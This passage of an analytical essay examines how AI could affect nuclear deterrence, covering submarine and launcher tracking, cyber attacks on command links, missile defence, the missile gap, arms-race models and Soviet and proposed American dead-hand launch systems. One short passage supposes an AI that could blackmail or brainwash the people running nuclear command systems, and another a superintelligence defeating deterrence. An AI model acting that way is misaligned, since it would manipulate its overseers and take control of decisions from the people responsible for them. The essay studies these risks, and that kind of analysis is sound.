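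Geist's other argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size. Each new sensor reading has to fit with all the others, and Geist argues that in the worst case the work grows faster than any supply of computers. No one yet knows whether all such problems have fast solutions. Lin points out that real battlefields may not be worst cases and that approximate answers often take much less computing. But a disarming strike based on an approximate answer that found 95 of 100 launchers would leave five to retaliate.

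Predictions that weapons would soon be impossible to hide have been wrong before. In 1996 General Ronald Fogelman, then head of the US Air Force, expected that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would be possible to find, track and target anything moving on the earth's surface. That period is over, and Russia and China still rely on missiles carried by trucks.

### Submarines

The sea protects submarines better than forests or tunnels protect trucks. Seawater blocks nearly all radio waves and light, so radar is of little use, and the main way to find a submarine is to listen for it. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and water conditions distort it. Background noise from ships increases as trade grows, while submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have occasionally collided with each other.

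AI could help find submarines by picking out a faint pattern from many weak signals. Winter-Levy describes a system that would combine sonar, magnetic sensors that respond to a steel hull, and satellite radar that might show the slight wake a submerged submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and most of these drones have little endurance and struggle to transmit their findings without being detected. Some would also have to operate in waters where the other side could remove them.

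Navies can also counter detection by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China keep many of their submarines fairly close to home, where their own sensor networks can warn of forces hunting them. The political scientist Andrew Lim has suggested that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no hostile navy could reach them.

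Lieber and Press included submarines among the forces that better sensors might expose. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange that included Lieber and Press, contains the objection that the two had given no valid technical basis for this judgment about American submarines. Winter-Levy cites a more recent study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. The Soviet experience is a reason not to extend that confidence to every navy. A country with a few noisy boats and one narrow exit to the sea could lose its protection much sooner than the United States.

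### Command links

A state could keep all its launchers and still be unable to use them if it lost its command system. A hundred launchers scattered over a continent may depend on orders from the same few people, sent over the same few links, so the command system is the most obvious shared weakness in an arsenal. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that accurate weapons and better sensors have already made command systems easier to destroy. AI could also speed up the search for flaws in the software these systems run on.

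James Fearon considers this threat in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). His main countermeasure is the air gap, which keeps a system physically separate from outside networks. The system still needs some radio links, for which he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. Random codes that crews use only once don't depend on a difficult mathematical problem for their security, so better codebreaking software would not help an attacker, though someone could still steal the tables.

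The effects of a cyber attack would probably also be temporary. Unless the attacker destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government while the communication links were down, the state could repair the links and retaliate. A cyber attack is therefore more dangerous as part of a larger strike than alone, because even a short delay would give the attacker's missiles time to reach their targets.

Fearon admits that he has no good answer if AI could blackmail or brainwash the people who run the system. If it could not, he thinks mutual hacking might make leaders more cautious, since nobody planning a complicated attack could be sure that an enemy had not already tampered with their equipment. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that doesn't know its systems are compromised may instead enter a confrontation it would otherwise have avoided, with each side expecting to win.

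### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A missile defence that would fail against a full attack could still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. The United States has 44 interceptors for intercontinental missiles, and the blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. They would make little difference against hundreds of warheads. But suppose a first strike leaves the other side with ten missiles, each carrying one warhead, and the attacker fires four interceptors at each warhead. Each warhead would have a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about 66 per cent, provided the interceptors don't share a fault.

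Decoys would worsen the defender's odds. If two convincing decoys accompanied each warhead, the 44 interceptors would face 30 objects instead of ten, and about three warheads would get through on average. AI might learn to tell warheads from decoys by tiny differences in how they move or cool. It might also make interceptors cheap. Pimpale imagines thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit, which together could make a first strike practical. But cheaper manufacturing would also help the other side build missiles and decoys.

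President Trump's Golden Dome plan brings a perfect missile shield closer, but such a shield remains unlikely. Fearon considers it even less plausible than a perfect first strike, because nobody could test such a complicated system at full scale. Adversaries could use manoeuvring missiles, or weapons that travel partly in orbit and come down unpredictably. They could also bypass the shield by sending nuclear weapons underwater or smuggling them into cities. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, to get around American defences.

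### Would the leader in AI dominate its rivals?

Some writers expect AI to advance several military technologies at once, rather than one sensor or interceptor at a time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world completely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. If it sped up research enough, its owner might solve the problems of tracking, cyber attack and missile defence before anyone else could respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could change the prospects for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s.

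The belief that a rival will become unstoppable could by itself cause a war, because it gives a state a reason to attack while it still can. Political scientists call this preventive attack. The rival could promise not to use its advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the promise has to be credible, and it is hard to see who would enforce it once the rival was dominant.

Fearon thinks this reasoning starts from a mistake about nuclear weapons. Before 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the larger economy usually had the advantage. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy the cities without defeating the army first. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of the US population, yet its arsenal makes invading it extremely dangerous. Fearon compares earlier conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, and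 conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A richer state with better drones can still lose such an auction to a state that cares more about the outcome.

He argues that escaping this would require AI to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. The attacker's AI might estimate a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but leaders would have little reason to believe that figure without real trials to check it against. Turning new ideas into factories, weapons and trained units would also take time, which the other side could use to add decoys, hide more launchers or protect its communication links.

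This seems right about large, varied arsenals, and it is a strong argument against starting a war over a rival's AI programme. The argument is weaker where defenders have little time or money. Fearon expects countermeasures to work but says their speed will depend on politics and organisation. New hardware would give some warning, but new software that found submarines in recordings from existing underwater sensors might give none. Lieber and Press think technology is widening the gap between strong and weak nuclear states, and a poor country with a few dozen missiles can't copy every countermeasure available to the United States.

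Rendall and colleagues object that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them, so an attack that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. Fearon answers that if one may assume any ability at all, no policy can protect against it, and there is nothing left to discuss. Neither side can settle this with evidence about existing systems. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, takes a position between them, arguing that a large technological lead could make a first strike possible, but that success would not be certain enough to justify the risk.

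Preventive attack has its own practical problems. Rendall and colleagues expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which a rival's progress would call for an attack. These problems also weaken proposals to deter a race by threatening sabotage. Karl Mueller suggests in another chapter of the Perry World House volume that China might prefer to let American companies lead and then copy them.

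But Rendall and colleagues don't rule out such an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage, and leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes this more likely because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers already disagree about its status.

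### When belief is enough

An attacker with a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers has good reason to hold back, because it would probably face retaliation. The state that owns the launchers can accept the same estimate and still feel the need for more missiles, because it has more than one chance in three of losing its entire deterrent in an attack. Denis Healey, a British defence minister during the Cold War, noticed a similar difference between the Russians and America's European allies. He thought a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed a 95 per cent chance to feel safe.

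Geist and Lohn conclude that a tracking system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that works. The flawed system can't disarm a rival, but its owner might be tempted to use it as a threat, and the rival can't find out how good it is. In a crisis, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make leaders quicker to fire.

Fear of losing its retaliatory weapons has already influenced what Russia builds. Geist and Lohn say Russian leaders once planned to rely on mobile missiles and retire their large silo-based ones, but lost confidence that the mobile force would survive. They then invested in Sarmat, a heavy silo-based missile that carries several warheads. Such missiles are tempting targets and good first-strike weapons, so an investment meant to protect Russia's deterrent also gave the United States more reason to fear a first strike. Many Western observers likewise saw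 Poseidon, which was probably meant for retaliation, as a doomsday weapon.

China's buildup could have a similar cause. If its 320 new silos all held missiles and an attacker had a 90% chance of destroying each one, about 32 would survive. An attacker that couldn't tell which silos were full would have to use warheads on empty ones too. Building so many silos fits Zhang's view that Beijing fears American counterforce weapons and missile defences. But silos are the targets most vulnerable to accurate missiles, and a state worried only about its missiles surviving might have spent more on truck-mounted missiles and submarines. The silos would also suit a government that wanted parity with the United States or more power over its neighbours. China started building them around 2020, before the recent leap in AI and before Trump announced Golden Dome, so neither can explain why the work began,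 though either could be a reason to continue it.

Golden Dome also has explanations other than a plan to attack China. The January 2025 order that started it set the goals of defending the country against any foreign aerial attack and guaranteeing America's own second strike. A shield could be useful against North Korea's small arsenal, an accidental launch or conventional missiles, and the idea has appealed to American voters since Ronald Reagan promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete. But interceptors that could stop ten North Korean warheads could also stop ten Chinese warheads that had survived an American first strike, and Chinese planners have to allow for a later president with different aims.

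## Why does belief in a rival's lead hand decisions to machines?

Chinese planners who prepare for the worst may be overestimating what American interceptors will be able to do. American planners made a similar mistake between 1957 and 1961, when they believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles.

A belief like this could lead to automation in three steps. First, a government decides that its rival is ahead. Second, it fears an attack too fast for its leaders to answer, so it gives machines more of the work to save time. Third, it accepts less testing so that it can put those machines into service before the rival does. The "missile gap", the American name for the supposed Soviet lead, is strong evidence for the first step but not for the other two.

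### The missile gap

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. US intelligence agencies spent the next four years trying to work out how many of these missiles it was deploying. The table gives their main estimates, from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). It also gives the number they eventually settled on, from a later estimate published by the State Department.

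| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
| --- | --- |
| December 1957 | 500 by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |
| Later finding | 4 launchers of the first type, at one site |

The agencies had detected nearly every successful test flight of the missile and could estimate its range and accuracy with some confidence, but they knew very little about how many the Soviet Union was building. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in February 1961 that the evidence was so fragmentary that he and his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because they thought the threat was too serious to leave out.

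With little evidence, analysts relied on Soviet boasts and their own assumptions. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that mass production of the missiles had begun, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Analysts also reasoned, sensibly, that finding no launch sites didn't mean there were none, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country and President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy. But the Soviet Union had decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of these missiles, which were too cumbersome to field in large numbers, and to wait for a better design.

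Self-interest made the overestimates of Soviet missiles worse. In 1960 the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. Bird and Bird note in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA historical study, that the most exaggerated estimates came from the service most likely to benefit from a large threat. But self-interest can't explain the whole error, because even the Army and Navy overestimated by a factor of about 12.

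To correct it, analysts had to rule out missiles everywhere they could have been. The first fully successful Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. Even so, the CIA (1961) reported in June 1961 that it couldn't confirm any launch site beyond the test range, though it inferred that there were at least two to four. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force's dissent, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), put the figure at about 50 and predicted 250 by mid-1963.

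Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favoured the United States by 1961, and probably had since 1959. By then, alarm over the Soviet launches of 1957 had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes. Belief in a Soviet lead that didn't exist therefore helped to drive an arms race. But the United States responded mainly by building missiles, and this history contains no sign that the belief led it to give machines more authority.

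### Why a rival's AI is harder to judge

Satellites settled the argument about missiles, but they can't show what software a rival has. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control director on the US National Security Council, says that how each country is bringing AI into its armed forces is "a well-kept secret."

Even the owner may not know how good a system is. Khrushchev knew he was bluffing, but a government whose warning software has never faced a real attack could boast about it sincerely and be wrong. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that people often overrate a technology when it is new, then trust it too little after accidents or disappointments, and only later judge it accurately. A rival's intelligence service therefore has to estimate both how good the system is and how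 much its owner trusts it.

Armed forces are slow to adopt new technology, but that may not stop governments from fearing a rival's lead in AI. Perry World House expects the military uses of AI to take years rather than months to settle. If that is right, a rival with a model six months ahead of everyone else's has only a small military lead, and perhaps none. Governments could reassure themselves by looking at how slowly their own forces change. But in 1957 American analysts were too quick to infer a large deployed force from a successful test, and a government that sees an impressive AI demonstration could make the same mistake.

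### What a faster rival does to decision time

According to *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the US, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to use AI for what the Pentagon calls "decision advantage", the ability to process information and act on it sooner than an enemy can. The table below gives a time budget for a state that relies on launch on warning, and shows why a small gain in speed on one side can matter so much to leaders on the other. The 30-minute flight and the four minutes for detection are realistic, and the other figures are invented.

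| Minutes | 30-minute flight | 20-minute flight | 20-minute flight, faster software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the launch and raise the alarm | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Assess whether the attack is real | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Connect the leader and advisers | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Send the order and launch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Decision time left** | **14** | **4** | **7** |

If the rival moves its submarines closer or builds faster missiles, and the flight time falls by a third, from 30 minutes to 20, the leader's time to decide falls by more than 70 per cent, from 14 minutes to four. This is because the other steps still take 16 minutes.

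By the same arithmetic, small time savings are valuable. If software assesses the alarm in one minute instead of four, the leader has seven minutes to decide instead of four. This is a serious objection to the idea that speed takes decisions away from people, because in this case a machine does more of the work and the leader has more time to think. Horowitz argues that faster detection could allow slower, more deliberate reasoning in a crisis. Vaddi makes the same argument in ChinaTalk's interview, and thinks a few minutes could matter a lot to a president.

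The strength of the objection depends on how the software saves time. If it compares the same sensor readings faster, the leader gains three minutes and the alarm is just as reliable. If it doesn't wait for a second sensor to confirm the first, the leader gets more time to consider a less reliable alarm. Commanders could also use up the extra time themselves, for example by waiting longer before they wake the leader.

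Faster assessment can also save only so much time. With the faster software, the other steps still take 13 minutes, so a missile that arrives in 12 leaves no time to decide. To save more time, the state would mostly have to shorten the steps that involve people. It could decide on its response in advance, give commanders authority to launch without asking (pre-delegation), or let a machine act. Automation that helps a leader when a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive can therefore end up replacing the leader when it takes 12.

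AI planning can shorten the time a rival needs to prepare a launch, though not the missile's flight time. If AI cuts the time needed to plan an attack and move forces from three days to 12 hours, a state that takes a day to disperse its mobile launchers can no longer wait until it sees preparations. It would have to keep the launchers dispersed all the time, or react to much earlier and weaker signs of an attack, which it would probably need software to find.

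These deadlines would matter little to a state that was sure its submarines would survive. Its leader could wait for the missiles to land, find out who had fired them, and retaliate the next day. Horowitz therefore expects a state's confidence in its second-strike capability to influence how much it risks on AI, and thinks North Korea or even Pakistan may be more tempted by automation than the United States. He treats this as a prediction that still needs evidence. If he is right, believing that a rival is ahead pushes a state toward dangerous automation mainly when the rival's lead seems to threaten that state's ability to retaliate.

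Leaders can also automate for reasons that have little to do with a rival's technology. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on Russian nuclear policy who took part in the same interview as Vaddi, attributes Russia's automated launch system to fear of losing its leadership in a first strike and distrust of its own personnel. He doesn't think Moscow was trying to close a gap in automation.

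### Reciprocal fear

Time pressure becomes more dangerous when each side knows the other is under it. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would rather the burglar left, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war like this. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980 edition) begins with a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and simultaneous attacks are worth 0 to both. There is also some chance that a side attacks when it shouldn't, either by mistake or because its leaders are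 irrational.

If that chance is 20 per cent for each side, restraint is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 per cent, restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. Knowing that the other side is afraid gives neither side any extra reason to attack until the chance passes 50 per cent, when both attack at once. Fear doesn't build up gradually in Schelling's game, though readers might expect it to.

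Fear builds up when each side relies on a warning system that can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking plane. With the same equipment, a state can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. If it thinks an attack has become more likely, it will sensibly demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm, so its rival has more to fear and demands less evidence too.

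An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose each side would have a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake if it had nothing to fear from the other, and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees on the other side. Both end up at 2 per cent, or at 10 per cent if each adds nine-tenths of a point instead. If each adds a full point or more, the risk keeps rising until something outside the model stops it. Shorter decision time probably makes each side react more strongly, since a state with fewer minutes to check an alarm has to act on weaker evidence or risk doing nothing.

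Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive, but Schelling saw that such a deal would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could look at a radar, but they couldn't see how long a government would wait to be sure. AI doesn't remove this difficulty. A learning system may report a 70 per cent chance that an object is a missile, but someone still chooses the probability that triggers the alarm, and can change it without outsiders noticing.

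Better software could make both kinds of error rarer. Schelling warned that such improvements don't always help, because a state may then run the improved system at a setting that causes more false alarms. He also thought a richer state might be wise to pay to improve its rival's warning system.

His model probably overstates the danger from false alarms, because a false alarm in the model leads straight to an attack, whereas in reality alarms go to people who can doubt them. The results also depend on how much a side would gain from a surprise attack. In the simple game, if the gain were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the chance of an unprovoked attack would have to exceed 90 per cent before both sides attacked, while at a gain of 0.9 a chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough. Weapons that can survive a first strike lower the gain, but a belief that AI has made them easy to find raises it.

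### How pressure spreads from conventional war

Most military AI will probably be used far from nuclear weapons, but it could still put pressure on the people who control them. Horowitz examined this in his 2019 article "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, an outline of a talk on the subject, says autonomous weapons may operate faster and leave people with less control on the battlefield. The two are connected, because a force that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't.

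Fighting at machine speed can make an army lose sooner as well as win sooner, as Horowitz notes in NTI's *Risky Business*. A government that fears conventional defeat within hours, rather than weeks, may worry that its leaders will be dead or cut off before they can make a considered choice about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could push states towards launch on warning or pre-delegation, even if nobody has added AI to a nuclear system. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, create similar pressure. But he thinks AI also tempts people to hand judgment to the software, since people under time pressure rely more on quick intuition and may welcome a machine's answer.

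There are good reasons to doubt that the pressure would extend to nuclear command. Nuclear-armed states already plan for wars that go badly, so rapid defeat is not a new problem for them. A state can also lose its army quickly and still have the submarines that deter a nuclear attack. And leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, so they have a strong reason not to promise a nuclear response in advance.

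These objections are weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share radars, satellites or communication links. Suppose a swarm of drones destroys an air defence network whose radars also detect nuclear missiles, and does so in 20 minutes. The attacker may have wanted only to clear a path for its aircraft, but the defender has lost part of its nuclear warning system and can't tell whether that was the purpose. Although neither side has used a nuclear weapon, the defender's leaders now have less information and less time to decide how to respond.

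### Racing to the precipice

A state that wants faster machines must also decide how much to test them before using them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to create the first powerful AI.

Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. It also chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so with an enmity of 1 the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

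The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It depends on what the teams know. Suppose two teams have enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra 1 per cent risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety.

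Now suppose both know that one team's capability is 1.5 and the other's is 1.3. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.5, and the follower can beat it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. The follower will do so, because it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.2, where the follower can't get ahead even with no precautions. The leader still wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If its lead were 1 or more, it could keep full precautions.

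The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with a maximum capability of 2.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, ignorance is never less safe than knowledge, because a team that doesn't know the race is close has less reason to cut corners. But when enmity and the maximum capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they know they are weak, while teams that know everyone's do so when the race is close.

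This is compatible with the missile gap, where better information ended a false alarm. The satellites revealed that the United States was ahead, and in the model a leader with a large lead can be careful and still win. The model leaves out mistaken beliefs, but they could lead a team to take needless risks. If a team with a lead of 1 thought its lead was only 0.2, it would cut its safety to 0.2 and accept an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

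### Would armed forces cut corners?

Some of the model's assumptions fit nuclear-armed states fairly well. There are few of them, some are bitter rivals, and an army can often field a system sooner by testing it less. An accidental nuclear war would also harm both sides, as the disaster in the model does.

The model's finish line fits military automation much less well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clearly defined end, and point out that countries don't race to have a GDP. Military automation has no obvious end either. A state that gets better warning software two years after its rival has usually lost nothing permanent, so it has less reason to gamble than a team that gets only one chance. The model fits better if leaders think the first state to build some form of AI will dominate all the others.

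The model may be too optimistic in another respect. In it, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but both sides in a military competition deploy their systems. If each system had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19 per cent.

The most doubtful assumption is that a less safe system gives its owner an advantage. Horowitz points out that armed forces want systems that work, and a warning system full of flaws does not work. He says the difficulty of fully testing AI is one of the main obstacles to its adoption in the US military. Commanders can be cautious even about equipment that works. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better designs were available. In a survey from almost a decade ago, soldiers who call in air strikes preferred aircraft with a pilot on board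 to drones with identical capabilities. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said he wanted a crew on the new B-21 bomber because of its nuclear role.

This caution is probably the best protection against the race in the model, but it works only for flaws that people notice. A drone that keeps crashing will soon lose its supporters, but warning software could work well every day for years and still fail in a crisis, because nobody can test it on a real nuclear attack. Armed forces do sometimes field systems that they trust too much. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly forces after the military overestimated the system's ability to tell friend from foe.

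Distrust can also fade once a system is in use. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitoring a task did worse with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid than without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Too much distrust can also be harmful, since officers who ignore a good system may miss its warning that an alarm is false.

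Horowitz expects the risk to be highest when a technology is good enough to win enthusiastic support but still has serious safety problems. If progress is slow, armed forces will wait, and if it is fast, engineers may fix the problems before many systems are in service. Fear of a rival's lead could lengthen this dangerous period by persuading a government to deploy a system that its officers would otherwise have sent back for more testing.

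## Would any state let a machine launch nuclear weapons?

An officer who distrusts new warning software can still ignore it. Automated launch would remove that protection, because the system would fire nuclear weapons once preset conditions were met, without a further human decision.

Leaders who fear they will be killed before they can order nuclear retaliation may want the assurance that a machine would order it for them. A government might also want such a machine for coercion, since a rival may take a threat more seriously if the leader who made it can no longer call it off. The machine can guarantee retaliation even if nobody abroad has heard of it, but it can coerce a rival only if the rival knows about it, believes it is running and understands what would set it off.

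### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to automated launch with Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) traces the strategy behind the system to the late 1960s, when a government commission recommended that the country absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, rather than launch on warning. One Soviet document suggests that the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, provided someone was able to order them to fire.

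In peacetime, Soviet missile systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the warning system reported an attack, the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff would probably confer by telephone, and could then send a "preliminary command". That command only opened the channels that would carry a launch order, so the leaders could send it without being certain that the alarm was real. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate.

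The preliminary command also allowed a reserve command post to order a launch if the leaders no longer could. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors among the equipment. Command missiles carrying radio transmitters would then fly over the silos and broadcast the launch order.

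On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked what looked like an ordinary test of two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) reconstructs the event from interviews with people who designed and operated the command system. The General Staff had sent a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. The station sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, that missile relayed the order to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to Kamchatka.

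Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, thought the system made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who doubted an alarm could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if he was killed. If the link to the General Staff still worked and no more explosions followed for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system would shut down. If Yarynich was right, Perimeter relieved the time pressure that makes launch on warning dangerous.

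### Where the officers were

Accounts conflict over how much of Perimeter was automated. Blair wrote that a small team carried out some mechanical procedures and that the rest was "totally automated". *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) says three officers in a deep bunker were to launch the command missiles. In interviews in the early 1990s, one former Soviet general described a system that would fire everything automatically, while another official said the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.

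Podvig cites Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss a fully automatic mode. The Soviet Union would have switched it on in a period of high tension and told its adversary, to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and the documents show that the system never ran this way. He adds that nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators of the reserve post had. According to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but its capabilities remain unknown.

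Podvig's documents are better evidence than recollections, so a person probably did make the final decision to launch. Most accounts agree that what followed that decision was automatic, and that missiles could fire even if their crews were dead. The officers in the bunker would also have had little basis for refusing, because they would have known that their sensors had registered nuclear explosions and that Moscow wasn't answering, and they would have had nobody to ask.

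Soviet engineers were more willing to do without people in the warning system. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of the early-warning satellites at first included a visual channel so an operator could help judge what the satellites detected, but they later removed it. They argued that top specialists had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be upset.

The United States also had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but fear of accidents kept it from building them into a dead hand, according to *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control* (Reiner and Wehsener, 2019). It prepared for the loss of its leaders by giving more people authority to retaliate. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior commanders were authorized to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership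 and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States might need an automated system. They wrote in Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, for example, might arrive only six minutes after launch.

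Lowther and McGiffin considered several responses. The United States could make its missiles mobile so that more would survive an attack. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could put missiles near its rivals' borders so that the rivals would feel the same pressure and negotiate. Or it could build an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, select the fitting response from those the president had chosen in advance, and order it. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI had failed many times, and said their main concern was that decision time was shrinking, not which remedy the country chose.

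Unlike Perimeter, the system in the American proposal would not wait for explosions, so a false alarm would be far more dangerous. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, looked for visual confirmation and reported a false alarm. If he had reported a real attack, Soviet leaders would still have been expected to wait for explosions, which would not have come. Under the American proposal, nothing after the machine's own assessment would have exposed the mistake.

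Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, added safeguards. In manual mode, the system would only show the president the response he or she had chosen earlier for the most similar attack. In a crisis, the president could switch it to automatic and tell the adversary about the change. Assessments from several algorithms of different designs would have to match before any went forward, and a person would step in if they did not.

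This may not be enough if the algorithms make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three algorithms takes a harmless event for an attack once in 1,000 cases. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together once in a billion cases. But if every algorithm of this kind would misclassify the same one harmless event in 100,000, adding more of them can't bring the error rate below one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than one in a billion. Shared mistakes seem likely because, as Horowitz told Field, all such software would have to be trained on simulations of nuclear attacks.

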